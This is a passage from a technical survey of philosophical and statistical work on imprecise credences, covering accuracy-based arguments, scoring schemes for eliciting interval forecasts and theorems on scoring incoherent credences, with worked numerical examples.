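Schoenfield argues that this doesn't rescue the requirement to be imprecise, whatever kind of object replaces the number. Someone with credence [0.05, 0.95] in heads has the same credence in tails. If inaccuracy depends only on a person's credences and on which propositions are true, her inaccuracy is the same whether the coin lands heads or tails, as it is for someone with credence 0.5 in each. So if the interval were more accurate than 0.5 when the coin lands heads, it would also be more accurate when the coin lands tails, which would mean that nobody should ever have credence 0.5. But 0.5 is the right credence for a coin you know to be fair,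 so the interval is never more accurate than 0.5.

The natural reply is that a range of scores from 0.0025 to 0.9025 can't be compared with a score of 0.25. Schoenfield accepts that this may be true, but answers that if the interval is never more accurate than 0.5, accuracy can't be the reason that someone has to hold it. Joyce can show at most that imprecise credences are allowed this way.

Even that creates a problem, because neither 0.5 nor the interval is ever more accurate than the other. This holds for a fair coin too, so accuracy gives someone who knows that the coin is fair no reason to prefer 0.5 to [0.05, 0.95]. That conflicts with David Lewis's Principal Principle, which requires people to match their credences to known chances. Schoenfield concludes that anyone who wants to base the principle on accuracy should deny that such imprecise credences are even permissible.

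Berger and Das suggest a repair in *Accuracy and Credal Imprecision*. For a coin known to be fair, the interval contains values, such as 0.05, that nobody with that evidence could rationally hold as a precise credence. If accuracy rules out each of these credences, it also counts against a credal set that contains them. This repair depends on judging the set by its members, so the accuracy of the set as a whole no longer settles whether someone may hold it.

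Joyce's reply concerns only belief. Even if a credence's inaccuracy can be a range of values, an experimenter still has to pay a forecaster a definite amount.

### Evidence as the reason for imprecision

Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler keep the single number, accept the ties and give up Strict Immodesty. Joyce defends Strict Immodesty by comparing a person who expects another credence to be more accurate than her own with someone who says, "It's raining, but I don't believe it." Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler reply that this shows only that she shouldn't think another credence better, and that she may still think another just as good. An experimenter wants the person's own credence to come out as the only best one. That is a reason to look for a strictly proper score, but it doesn't show that belief works the same way.

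On their view, the case for imprecise credences rests on the quality of the evidence. If one person has flipped a mysterious coin many times and judged it fair, and another knows nothing about it, the first should have credence 0.5 in heads and the second might well have [0, 1], although the two credences may be equally accurate. Similarly, someone who believes that President Chester Arthur wore mutton chops because he thinks all nineteenth-century presidents did is as accurate on this point as a historian, but his belief is less well founded.

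Schoenfield's conclusion is compatible with this. She says that if unspecific evidence makes imprecise credences rational, an interest in accuracy doesn't explain why. She disagrees with people like Joyce, who want accuracy to explain everything.

Berger and Das challenge this compromise. They note that Schoenfield's first proof covers only two possibilities, such as heads and tails. Someone who also wonders whether the coin is fair has four: fair and heads, fair and tails, biased and heads, biased and tails. If two belief states tie in one of these cases, each could still do better than the other in some of the remaining three, so they need not tie overall. Berger and Das then extend the result by assuming that the accuracy of a whole belief state depends only on the accuracy of its credence in each proposition, taken one at a time. On that assumption, the tie with an exact state holds for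 any number of possibilities, and some imprecise states do worse than a tie.

Their example uses a four-sided and a five-sided die, but a coin and a four-sided die show the same thing. Suppose you have no idea how either is biased, so your credence is [0, 1] for each side of the coin and each face of the die. Let r be the exact credence that is always as accurate as [0, 1]. For the coin, r has to be 0.5, because otherwise your two credences are as accurate as an incoherent pair, and some coherent pair is more accurate however the coin lands. But then your credences for the die are as accurate as 0.5 on each of the four faces, which add up to 2. Their total Brier loss is 0.25 + 3 × 0.25 = 1 whichever face comes up, while the loss for an exact 0.25 on each face is only 0.5625 + 3 × 0.0625 = 0.75.

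Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler's compromise works only if accuracy doesn't settle which credences to hold, so that evidence can decide. Berger and Das conclude that it fails in cases like this one, where the evidence would favour credences that are certain to be less accurate than a known alternative.

The weak point is the assumption that accuracy adds up proposition by proposition. A measure could instead score a whole credal set by its centre, which is 0.5 for each side of the coin and 0.25 for each face of the die. The imprecise state then ties with an exact one in both cases. Berger and Das find their assumption independently attractive but admit that it has an odd consequence. For example, a set of coherent credence functions might give heads and tails each a range from 0.2 to 0.8. Adding an incoherent function that gives 0.8 to both leaves those ranges unchanged, so on their assumption the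 set is exactly as accurate as before. The tie therefore seems much better supported than the outright loss.

The appeal to evidence also faces an objection unrelated to scoring. In 2015 it would have been strange to say that the evidence required a credence of exactly 0.63451 in Hillary Clinton becoming the next president. Schoenfield remarks that an interval such as [0.3423, 0.8746] is no less strange, since it has two exact ends to justify. The difficulty is easy to miss in the coin examples because the description of the case supplies the ends. Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, raises the same worry about arbitrariness and proposes that people in this position are uncertain about what to believe. On her account, removing the idealisation behind sharp-ended intervals turns the imprecise view into a kind of precise one.

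### Changing the decision rule or the target

Jason Konek still tries to justify imprecise credences by appeal to accuracy, measured with a single number. He scores a credal set by a weighted average of the inaccuracies of its most accurate and least accurate members. The believer then chooses by a Hurwicz criterion. Konek argues that someone with an exact credence gambles too much on where the truth will turn out to be.

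For example, suppose the inaccuracy of an imprecise credence is 0.75 times the Brier score of its most accurate member plus 0.25 times that of its least accurate member. However the coin lands, an exact credence of 0.5 in heads has an inaccuracy of 0.25, while the interval [0.25, 0.75] has an inaccuracy of 0.75 × 0.0625 + 0.25 × 0.5625, or about 0.19. No other credence does as well as this interval for a believer who uses a Hurwicz criterion with at least half the weight on the worst result, so she should have an imprecise credence.

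The same is true if she knows that the coin is fair. The interval beats 0.5 whether the coin lands heads or tails, so knowing the chance makes no difference. Berger and Das reject Konek's score for this reason. The accuracy argument for obeying the probability axioms requires that nothing beat an exact coherent credence in every outcome. The weights determine the interval's width. With a weight of 0.6 on the most accurate member, the best interval is [0.4, 0.6] both for the fair coin and for a coin she knows nothing about. An experimenter who paid by this score would get the same report from people in very different states of knowledge.

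In *Chancy Accuracy and Imprecise Credence*, the philosopher Jennifer Carr makes the same complaint, that on Konek's view imprecision depends on what a person values and not on her evidence. Carr proposes measuring a credence's accuracy by how close it is to the chance of the event instead of to the outcome. In an example from Alan Hájek, an event with a chance of 0.3 happens. Avital's credence in it was 0.3 and Ben's was 1. Ben did better by the usual measure, but there is a sense in which Avital had it right.

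Suppose a coin's chance of heads could only be 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. The table gives the squared distance from each possible chance to the closest and farthest members of three credal sets.

| Credence in heads | If the chance is 0.2 | If the chance is 0.5 | If the chance is 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exactly 0.5 | 0.09 and 0.09 | 0 and 0 | 0.09 and 0.09 |
| 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 | 0 and 0.36 | 0 and 0.09 | 0 and 0.36 |
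| Everything from 0 to 1 | 0 and 0.64 | 0 and 0.25 | 0 and 0.64 |

Carr's rule first compares credal sets by their members closest to the chance. It eliminates any set if some rival does at least as well at every possible chance and better at one or more, which rules out the precise credence 0.5. It then compares the remaining sets by their farthest members, which rules out [0, 1]. The surviving sets contain all three possible chances and go no wider, as defenders of imprecise credences want. This works only if the target is chance. If the target were truth, its only possible values would be 0 and 1, and the first step would favour [0, 1] for everyone.

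The result depends heavily on the order of the two steps. If the farthest members came first, the exact 0.5 would rank best, since its distances of 0.09, 0 and 0.09 are smaller than the other sets' at every chance. Carr chooses the order because it gives the right ranges, so someone who didn't already accept those ranges would have little reason to adopt it. Carr is sceptical that rationality ever requires imprecise credences.

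Chances also change. Once someone has tossed a fair coin out of your sight, the chance of heads is 0 or 1, and the rule requires you to widen your credence from 0.5 to [0, 1] although you have lost no information. Carr responds by measuring accuracy against the chances at a series of times. Elicitation is harder for a more basic reason, because the payer has to know the chance to work out the payment, which is possible for an experimenter who filled the urn herself but not for a weather service.

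### Credences that widen or narrow without new evidence

Someone with an exact, coherent credence who measures accuracy by a strictly proper score expects every other exact credence to be less accurate, so she has a reason not to change her credence arbitrarily. Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield point out in *Dilating and Contracting Arbitrarily* that she loses this reason when exact and imprecise credences tie in expected accuracy.

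They imagine Delia, whose credence in intelligent life on other planets is 0.1, as her evidence supports. She would enjoy believing in aliens. She measures inaccuracy by a range, as Joyce suggests, and counts one credal set as more accurate than another only if each of its members is more accurate than every member of the other. By that standard, [0, 1] is never less accurate than 0.1, because 0.1 is one of its members, so she moves to [0, 1]. Since 0.9 is also a member, it is never less accurate than [0, 1], so she moves to 0.9 and becomes confident that there are aliens.

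One could add a rule against such sequences of steps, but Builes and colleagues doubt that accuracy can justify it. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler have a better response because they already let evidence constrain belief separately from accuracy, so they can say that Delia's evidence rules out her first step.

Builes and colleagues try to block that step with a different idea of accuracy, on which credences are accurate if they lead to true guesses. Suppose Delia's credence in rain tomorrow is 0.4, and she has to guess either that it will rain or that a fair coin will land heads. She should guess heads. If she widened her credence to [0.3, 0.7], neither guess would be more likely according to every credence in that range, so either would be acceptable. Widening a credence never takes away an acceptable guess, and it adds some that she now thinks are worse, so she has a reason to stay at 0.4.

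Narrowing is different because a person who goes from [0.3, 0.7] to 0.4 loses some acceptable guesses, but none that she thought were better than the ones she keeps. Builes and colleagues give the example of two friends planning an evening, where the one who would enjoy anything can let the fussy one choose, but the fussy one would be unwise to let the other decide. They accept that people may narrow their credences arbitrarily, but recognise that many will find this hard to believe. Delia could no longer get from 0.1 to 0.9, but someone who started at [0, 1] could go to 0.9 with no evidence.

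They defend narrowing on the grounds that it permits no new behaviour. They assume a decision theory that forbids an act only if every member of the credal set forbids it, so anything a person may do at 0.9 was already permitted at [0, 1]. Narrowing is still a problem for anyone trying to elicit her credence, because she may settle on 0.9 just to fill in a form that asks for one number. Her report would then be sincere, and a strictly proper score would reward it as truthful, but it would reveal nothing about the imprecise credence she had before she saw the form.

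## Scoring schemes that do elicit imprecise credences, and what they assume

An elicitor who wants a forecaster to report "60 to 80 per cent" instead of an arbitrary single number has to change how the forecaster is paid. The impossibility proofs cover schemes in which one report earns one number. Some schemes avoid them by paying in two currencies, while others add a lottery or ask for a whole list of forecasts. All of them assume something about how the forecaster chooses when the probabilities in her credal set rank her options differently, and the result often depends more on that assumption than on the payment. The examples below show this by applying each scheme to a forecaster whose credence in rain tomorrow is [0.6, 0.8].

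### Two Brier scores in order of priority

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved that no continuous score is strictly proper for intervals, but they also found a scheme that avoids this result. It keeps the two Brier scores but ranks them instead of adding them. The score for the lower end includes a penalty of 1 on dry days, and the score for the upper end includes the same penalty on wet days.

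This table gives the forecaster's worst expected loss for four reports, as the chance of rain varies from 0.6 to 0.8.

| Report | Lower-end score alone | Upper-end score alone | Sum of the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| [0.6, 0.8] | 0.64 | 0.96 | 1.52 |
| Exactly 0.6 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 1.48 |
| Exactly 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.97 | 1.50 |
| Exactly 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.96 | 1.56 |

If she follows gamma-maximin, the lower-end score alone elicits 0.6 and the upper-end score alone elicits 0.8. If she is scored by their sum, she does best by reporting 0.6 for both ends. The expected total for that report is worst when the chance of rain is 0.6, and at that chance 0.6 is also the best upper end to report.

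A lexicographic score compares the losses on the lower and upper ends in order instead of adding them. The forecaster first compares reports by their worst expected loss on the lower end, which leaves only reports that start at 0.6. These all tie, so she then compares them by their worst expected loss on the upper end, which leaves [0.6, 0.8] as her only best report.

The scheme needs two rewards ranked so that no amount of the second makes up for the slightest loss of the first, and money doesn't work like this. Suppose an elicitor imitates the ranking by paying both scores in money and shrinking the upper-end score to a thousandth of its size, so that it only breaks ties. The forecaster would then report exactly 0.6 instead of an interval. The much larger lower-end score fixes the worst case at a 0.6 chance of rain, and at that chance the upper-end score is also lowest for a report of 0.6.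 She saves only 0.00004, but nothing in the payment gives her a reason to report a higher upper end. The same happens with any weight on the upper-end score up to 1.5. With a weight of 4 or more she reports exactly 0.8, and in between she reports a single number between 0.6 and 0.8. No weighting brings back the interval, so the lexicographic score isn't the limit of a series of ordinary payments.

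The scheme also relies on her following gamma-maximin. If she instead uses a Hurwicz criterion that weights her best and worst expected results equally, she reports 0.7 for both ends. If the worst expected result gets three quarters of the weight, she reports [0.65, 0.75]. An elicitor who knew her weight could recover the true interval unless the weight was one half, because every interval centred on 0.7 would then produce the same report. Under E-admissibility, any lower end from 0.6 to 0.8 is acceptable, so the first score doesn't determine which one she reports.

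### Tossing a coin between the two scores

A lottery looks like a more practical way to keep the two scores separate. The forecaster reports an interval, and the elicitor tosses a fair coin to decide which of the two scores the forecaster receives.

Whether this works depends on how she thinks about the toss. If she treats the procedure as one gamble, she calculates each report's expected loss at each chance of rain, averaging over the coin, and compares the reports by their worst cases. Averaging halves every figure in the last column of the table. An honest report has a worst-case expected loss of 0.76 and an exact 0.6 has one of 0.74, so she reports 0.6.

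If she considers each result of the coin separately, she finds the worst case for each score and then averages the two. An honest report now has a penalty of (0.64 + 0.96)/2 = 0.80, while reporting exactly 0.6 has a penalty of (0.64 + 1.00)/2 = 0.82. She reports [0.6, 0.8], which has a lower penalty than any other report.

The second way of thinking is a little odd. It amounts to fearing a 0.6 chance of rain if the coin lands heads and a 0.8 chance if it lands tails, although no probability in her credal set makes rain depend on the coin. But the first way is awkward too. Suppose she reports 0.6 and the coin then selects the upper-end score. Her worst expected loss is now 1.00, and it would be 0.96 if she had reported 0.8, so she would accept a penalty of up to 0.04 to change an answer she had good reason to give before the toss. A gamma-maximin forecaster can therefore make a plan and want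 to abandon it when nothing has happened except a coin toss she expected.

The elicitor can avoid the issue by tossing the coin first and telling her only about the score it selects. She then reports one end truthfully, and the elicitor never learns the other. This would suit someone who wants the average lower and upper probabilities across a large panel of forecasters, but it wouldn't show how wide any one person's credence is.

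### Listing every acceptable forecast

Schervish and colleagues keep an ordinary strictly proper score and look at all the single-number forecasts that the forecaster would accept under it. Here are her expected Brier losses at the two ends of her credal set.

| Forecast | If the chance of rain is 0.6 | If the chance of rain is 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
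| 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

Their proof relies on the fact that, under any strictly proper score, a forecast's expected loss keeps rising as it moves away from the true probability in either direction. So 0.9 does worse than 0.8 at every chance from 0.6 to 0.8, and both E-admissibility and maximality reject 0.9. Both rules accept every forecast from 0.6 to 0.8, because each is best at one of the chances in her set.

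The two rules disagree if the credal set has a gap, as it did for the coin from the factory. Suppose she thinks the chance of rain is either 0.6 or 0.8. E-admissibility rules out a report of 0.7, but maximality allows it, because any higher report does worse if the chance is 0.6 and any lower report does worse if it is 0.8.

A method that fills in gaps like this can attribute to people a view that none of them holds. Schervish and colleagues imagine two experts who agree that events A and B are independent. One gives A a probability of 0.4 and B 0.2, and the other gives A 0.6 and B 0.8. An even mixture of their opinions gives each event a probability of 0.5, but raises the probability of A to 0.56 if B happens. The mixture treats B as evidence for A, which both experts deny. Schervish and colleagues therefore prefer E-admissibility to maximality as the basis for elicitation.

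A gamma-maximin forecaster has only one acceptable forecast. Each continuous strictly proper score has one forecast that loses the same amount whether or not the event happens, which is 0.5 for the Brier score. Schervish and colleagues prove that a gamma-maximin forecaster reports this equal-loss forecast if it lies within her credence range, and otherwise reports the point in her range nearest to it. Under the Brier score, a forecaster with a credence of [0.6, 0.8] therefore reports 0.6.

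This also explains how the lower-end and upper-end scores work. Adding a penalty of c to the Brier loss on dry days moves the forecast whose loss is the same on wet and dry days from 0.5 to (1 − c)/2. A penalty of 1 moves it to 0, and the point of any credal set nearest to 0 is its lower end. The same penalty on wet days moves it to 1, and the nearest point is then the upper end. For this forecaster, a penalty of 0.6 on wet days would be enough to elicit 0.8.

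#### Reasons to give the whole list

A forecaster who follows E-admissibility has little reason to report the whole list, since she can satisfy the elicitor by naming only 0.7.

Paying a forecaster for a forecast chosen at random from her list gives her a reason to shorten it. Suppose she lists 0.6 and 0.8. Under squared-error loss, she loses 0.10 on average if it rains and 0.50 if it doesn't, but listing only 0.7 would reduce those losses to 0.09 and 0.49. Schervish and colleagues prove more generally that any lottery over different forecasts does worse than some alternative whatever happens. If the elicitor instead pays her for whichever forecast on the list turns out best, she can guarantee zero loss by listing every number from 0 to 1.

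The impossibility proofs also apply to more elaborate payments. If her list covers an unbroken range, it is an interval, so any rule that turns the list and the weather into an expected payment is a score for intervals. The proofs rule out every continuous rule of this kind, as long as she judges a lottery by its expected loss.

This leaves two ways to use the result. The elicitor can pay the forecaster based on one forecast, which she names separately, and rely on her goodwill to list every forecast she considers admissible, since the list doesn't affect her pay. Or the elicitor can ask for single forecasts on many similar occasions. If the forecaster names 0.62 on one occasion and 0.78 on another with the same evidence, and she follows E-admissibility, both numbers belong to her credal set. But a forecaster with imprecise credences could always say 0.7, just as someone with a precise credence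 would, so this method gives only a lower bound on the width of a credal set.

#### Quantities with several possible values

Schervish and colleagues extend the method from one event to whole probability distributions. They break a distribution into a list of yes-or-no questions, such as whether rainfall will be at most 1 mm or at most 2 mm, and add up the scores with weights that shrink fast enough to keep the total finite. Under E-admissibility, the method again recovers the exact credal set.

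Under Gamma-maximin, a forecaster's answers depend on which events the elicitor asks about. Take a forecaster who has no idea whether tomorrow will be dry, bring light rain or bring heavy rain. If the elicitor asks for the probability of each and uses the Brier score, she gives a third to each. If the elicitor instead asks for the probabilities of "dry" and "dry or light rain", she says 0.5 to both, which guarantees a loss of 0.5. The answers that match her earlier ones, 1/3 and 2/3, would lose 5/9 if there is heavy rain. But answering 0.5 to both implies that light rain has zero probability. If she then learns that it won't be dry, her answers imply that heavy rain is certain, although she started with no information about the weather.

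### A share in the decision maker's results

*Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* includes the person who will use the forecast in its model. Suppose the organiser of an outdoor market must decide what fraction of the stalls to cover. If he covers a fraction a, he loses (1 − a)² from soaked stalls when it rains and a² from wasted canvas when it doesn't. If he has an exact probability of rain, he minimises his expected loss by covering that fraction of the stalls.

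A decision maker can't choose an action from an interval alone, so he needs an aggregation rule, which turns the range of expected results for each action into one figure. The figure might be the average of the two ends or the worst expected result. He announces the rule before the forecaster reports, uses it to act on her report, and pays her a tailored score, which is a fixed fee plus a share of his results. If she judges her own prospects by the same rule, an honest report is always among her best, because it leads him to choose the action she would choose for him.

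[0.6, 0.8] is a best report for her, but other reports are equally good. If he averages the ends, he covers 70% of the stalls whether she reports [0.6, 0.8] or exactly 0.7. If he looks at the worst case, he covers 60% whether she reports [0.6, 0.8] or any other interval that starts at 0.6. By Lemma 4.10, the same holds for all Pareto-efficient rules, meaning rules that never overturn a preference shared by every probability in the credal set.

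According to the same lemma, a tailored score is strictly proper for exact probabilities when every probability has a unique best action. This isn't quite enough, because different probabilities must also have different best actions. If the organiser can only go ahead or cancel, and he cancels whenever rain is more likely than not, then 0.7, [0.6, 0.8] and [0.55, 0.95] all lead him to cancel and earn the same pay. A tailored score can distinguish between credences only if they lead the decision maker to act differently.

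#### Drawing the rule at random

The organiser makes honesty the only best report by announcing how he will draw the final rule, but not the rule itself. After she reports, he picks a point at random from her interval, with every point equally likely, and covers that fraction of the stalls. Corollary 5.4 states that a score of this kind is strictly proper for imprecise forecasts, provided that every weighting of the ends has some chance of being drawn.

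The proof requires her to evaluate the draw using the probability at the same relative position in her own credal set. If he picks the point a quarter of the way up her reported interval, she uses 0.65, and if he picks the top, she uses 0.8. If she reports honestly, the fraction he covers therefore always matches the probability she uses. Her expected loss is then about 0.207, compared with 0.210 for reporting an exact 0.7 and 0.220 for an exact 0.6.

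Now suppose that she doesn't let his draw affect how likely she thinks rain is. If she reports [0.6, 0.8], the covered fraction varies between 60% and 80%, and her average loss is 0.0933 if it rains and 0.4933 if it doesn't. If she reports exactly 0.7, she loses 0.09 or 0.49. Whether or not it rains, reporting the midpoint of any interval instead of the interval itself lowers her average loss by one twelfth of the square of the interval's width. So she should claim a precision that she doesn't have, as one would expect from the impossibility proofs.

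The scheme therefore depends almost entirely on the forecaster adopting the organiser's rule as her own. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* includes this adoption in its definition of what she wants. In its simulation of a forecaster with credence [0.4, 0.6], the randomised score has a single peak at the honest report. But the simulation uses the same definition, so it checks the algebra and provides little evidence about whether anyone would behave this way.

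One argument for the assumption is that a forecaster with a credal set can't rank all her options, so she may as well use her client's preferences where she has none. This makes sense when he announces a single fixed rule. With the random draw, however, she can already rank 0.7 above [0.6, 0.8], because 0.7 has the lower expected loss under every probability in her credal set. A rule that makes her prefer the interval therefore overrides a preference she already has. Each rule that he might draw is Pareto-efficient on its own, but averaging over the draw in the way the corollary requires is not.

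The randomised score is a finer version of the coin toss between the two Brier scores. Both work for a forecaster who treats each result of the lottery as a separate problem, with its own worst case or its own weighting, but not for one who treats the lottery as a whole. A consultant who identifies closely with her client might treat each result separately. But if she will adopt his way of weighing her uncertainty because he asks her to, she might also report her interval on request, and he could pay her a flat fee instead of scoring her.

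The scheme also has a drawback for the organiser, who must let a random draw decide how many stalls to cover. It is easiest to apply to a single event, where a credal set has two ends. With three possible outcomes, a credal set can have any number of corners, and the corollary does not establish how weights for the corners of the reported set carry over to the corners of the true one.

### Penalties for bad bets and missed chances

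The philosopher Jason Konek accepts that no single continuous score can make honest reporting the only optimal strategy, and he looks for scores that are still useful. *Evaluating Imprecise Forecasts* (Konek 2023) starts with how US forecasters judged models of the COVID-19 pandemic. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected interval forecasts of cases, hospital admissions and deaths. By November 2021, its organizers were building their combined forecast from the ten models that had scored best over the previous twelve weeks.

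The Hub's score adds the width of the interval to a penalty for missing. For an 80% interval, the penalty is 10 for each unit by which the true value falls outside, so an interval of 100 to 200 admissions loses 100 if the answer is 150 and 400 if it is 230. A modeller with one exact distribution for admissions does best on average by honestly reporting its 10th and 90th percentiles. That interval is not an imprecise credence. If rain is coded as 1 and no rain as 0, a forecaster with an exact credence of 0.7 in rain does best by reporting [0, 1], which always loses 1. Reporting [0.6, 0.8] would lose 3.4 on average.

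Konek wants to score imprecise credences themselves, and he describes each one by the bets that go with it. A gamble is almost desirable for a forecaster if she expects to at least break even on it at every probability in her credal set. If her credence in rain is [0.6, 0.8], she should be willing to buy a ticket for 0.55 that pays 1 if it rains, and to sell one for 0.85, but she should refuse to do either at 0.70. If it does rain, selling at 0.85 loses her 0.15, which Konek calls a type 1 error. Refusing to buy at 0.70 means she misses a gain of 0.30, which is a type 2 error. Her score is the total size of her errors over all possible gambles. A forecaster with a wider interval accepts fewer bets, so she makes fewer type 1 errors and more type 2 errors.

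A version with only rain tickets, at prices spread evenly from 0 to 1, shows what these scores do. Let missed gains count at face value and multiply losses from bad bets by b. The report [p, q] then has these losses:

Loss if it rains = ½[(1 − p)² + b(1 − q)²]

Loss if it doesn't = ½[bp² + q²]

When b is 1, this is half the sum of two ordinary Brier scores, and the midpoint of an interval always scores better than the interval. Konek proves more generally that if both types of error count equally, a forecaster with an exact credence expects her own set of bets to do better than any other. The score is therefore strictly proper for exact credences and cannot elicit imprecise ones.

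Imprecise reports do well when bad bets count for more than missed gains. With b at about 1.63, [0.6, 0.8] loses 0.113 if it rains and 0.614 if it doesn't, while an exact 0.7 loses 0.118 and 0.645. No other report does at least as well as [0.6, 0.8] in both cases. But the score now favours intervals for everyone, including someone with an exact credence of 0.7, who does best by reporting about [0.59, 0.79]. A gamma-maximin forecaster whose credence is [0.6, 0.8] does best by reporting about [0.48, 0.71].

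The multiplier b determines the width of the reported interval, leaving the forecaster's opinion to determine only its location. The elicitor had to choose b with [0.6, 0.8] in mind to make that interval a sensible report. Konek's earlier score, which combined the accuracy of the most and least accurate members of a credal set, had the same weakness.

Consistent with this, Konek wants to show that for every coherent set of almost desirable gambles there is some reasonable score under which no rival beats that set and every incoherent set has a rival that beats it. He shows that incoherent sets have such rivals under one family of scores with three possible states of the world and unequal penalties. For an arbitrary credal set over three states, he gives a method for building a suitable score, which he calls "lamentably baroque". No rival beats the chosen set under that score, but whether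 every incoherent set has a rival that beats it depends on two conjectures he does not prove.

He concedes that his scores encourage tactical forecasting and argues that this is sometimes welcome. An expert who is terrified of error may have needlessly vague opinions, and a score that pushes her towards a narrower report could extract something useful. Public health officials might instead want experts to report as if they feared false claims more than they do. He also points out that training a neural network to output intervals requires a score with a gradient, which a lexicographic score lacks. These are good reasons to have such scores, but if the elicitor chooses the penalty to correct for the expert's temperament, the reported interval depends on both the penalty and her credence, and the elicitor can't separate their effects without already knowing a fair amount about her.

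### Scoring by the worst case

Fröhlich and Williamson (2024) score an imprecise forecast by the loss to a user who chooses the action with the smallest worst-case expected loss over the reported interval. In the market example, a report of [0.6, 0.8] leads the user to cover 60% of the stalls, and a report of exactly 0.6 earns the same score. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* notes that such a score is proper but not strictly proper.

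Fröhlich and Williamson concentrate on calibration, the match between forecasts and frequencies. A forecaster with exact credences is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days on which she gives rain a probability of 0.7. For exact forecasts, a good expected score and good calibration go together, but Fröhlich and Williamson found that imprecise forecasts can have one without the other.

Suppose we call an interval calibrated if the frequency of rain falls inside it, and it rains on 75% of the days on which our forecaster has the credence [0.6, 0.8]. Her honest interval contains 0.75, so it is calibrated, but an exact report of 0.6 is not. The worst-case score is the same for both reports, so she can follow her incentives perfectly and still give miscalibrated forecasts. Calibration in this sense is not enough either, because a forecaster who reports [0, 1] every day is always calibrated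 but gives users nothing to act on.

The lost end of the interval matters when several people use the same forecast. Suppose a second stallholder faces an extra loss of 0.6 on wet days, whatever she does. Her worst case is at the upper end, and her safest choice is to cover 80%. An exact report of 0.6 is enough for the organiser but misleads the stallholder. A forecaster who doesn't know her users' losses should therefore send the interval, but a score based on one user's loss gives her no reason to.

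The table sets out the schemes side by side, with the assumptions that each needs.

| Scheme | What it elicits | How the forecaster must choose | What the elicitor must know or provide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lexicographic Brier score | Both ends of the interval | Gamma-maximin, one score at a time | Her decision rule, and two rewards of which one always takes priority |
| Coin toss after the report | Both ends | Gamma-maximin, separately for each result of the toss | That she doesn't judge the lottery as a whole |
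| Coin toss before the report | One end | Gamma-maximin | Her decision rule |
| List of acceptable forecasts | The credal set with its gaps, or the full range between its ends | E-admissibility for the set, maximality for the range | Which of the two rules she follows, and that she will give a full list without pay for it |
| Tailored score with an announced rule | One number from the interval in the market example | The announced rule | A decision that responds to small changes in probability |
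| Tailored score with a random rule | Both ends | Each drawn rule, applied to her own credal set | That she adopts the drawn rule, and a decision maker willing to act on it |
| Konek's score with unequal penalties, for one event | An interval whose width depends on the penalties | Any rule that minimises expected loss when the credence is exact | Roughly how wide her credence is |
| Worst-case score | The point of the interval that is safest for one user | Gamma-maximin | That user's loss function |

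## Theorems on scoring agents whose credences are incoherent

A forecaster can have an exact credence in every proposition and still be incoherent. Suppose Ruth has credence 0.6 in A, the proposition that a new bridge will open this year, and credence 0.7 in not-A. Her credences in A and not-A add up to 1.3.

De Finetti showed that if an agent's credences in a claim and its negation add up to more than 1, some coherent pair of reports is sure to have a lower total Brier loss than her credences do. This result doesn't establish that she would report either that pair or her real credences. Her choice depends on how she calculates expected loss from incoherent credences, and the definition of a strictly proper score doesn't cover that case.

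### Moving to the nearest coherent reports

Ruth's total loss is 0.4² + 0.7² = 0.65 if the bridge opens and 0.6² + 0.3² = 0.45 if it doesn't. If she lowers each report by 0.15, to 0.45 for A and 0.55 for not-A, her loss falls to 0.605 if the bridge opens and 0.405 if it doesn't, a reduction of 0.045 either way.

A graph shows why, with the report for A on the horizontal axis and the report for not-A on the vertical axis. The perfect report is (1, 0) if the bridge opens and (0, 1) if it doesn't, and the total Brier loss is the squared distance from Ruth's report to the perfect one. The coherent reports lie on the straight line between the two perfect reports. Ruth's report, (0.6, 0.7), is off that line, and the closest point on it is (0.45, 0.55). The segment joining these two points is perpendicular to the line, so by Pythagoras's theorem her squared distance to either perfect report is the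 squared length of the segment plus the squared distance from (0.45, 0.55) to that perfect report. Reporting (0.45, 0.55) instead would therefore reduce her loss by 0.15² + 0.15² = 0.045 whether or not the bridge opens.

The same argument works for any finite list of events. Each possible state of the world gives a list of ones and zeros, and de Finetti showed that the coherent forecasts are exactly the weighted averages of those lists. These averages form a solid shape with the lists at its corners. An incoherent forecast lies outside the shape, and moving it to the shape's nearest point brings it closer to every corner.

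*Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) considers a forecast of 0.95 for one event and 0.55 for a wider event that includes it. These could be credences that a bridge will open this year and that it will open by the end of next year. The nearest coherent forecast is 0.75 for both. Its total squared error is lower by 0.08 if the bridge opens this year, 0.48 if it opens next year, and 0.08 if it opens later or never. With more than two possible states, the reduction can be larger than the squared distance between the two forecasts, but it can't be smaller.

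Under a strictly proper scoring rule, no different forecast can score at least as well as a coherent one in every state. If one did, a forecaster whose credences matched the coherent forecast would expect the other to score at least as well, which strict propriety rules out.

### How far the result generalises

Predd and colleagues extend the proof from the Brier score to every continuous strictly proper rule. Let H(p) be the loss that a forecaster with credence p expects if she reports it honestly. For the Brier score, H(p) = p(1 − p). For a fixed report x, her expected loss plotted against p is a straight line. Strict propriety means that this line touches the graph of H at x and lies above it everywhere else. The height of the line above the graph at p is the extra loss she expects from reporting x when her credence is p. For the Brier score this is (p − x)², which is again the squared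 distance.

Mathematicians call this height a Bregman divergence. It isn't always a true distance, because the expected score lost by reporting 0.2 with credence 0.4 can differ from that lost by reporting 0.4 with credence 0.2. But it satisfies the version of Pythagoras's theorem used in the proof.

The logarithmic score shows the difference this makes. Its loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Under this score Ruth loses 1.715 if the bridge opens and 1.273 if it doesn't. The nearest coherent reports are now about 0.445 and 0.555, with losses of 1.619 and 1.178, so they again reduce her loss by the same amount in both cases, about 0.095. The logarithmic loss is infinite when a forecaster gives probability 0 to something that happens, and Predd and colleagues need a separate argument for such forecasts.

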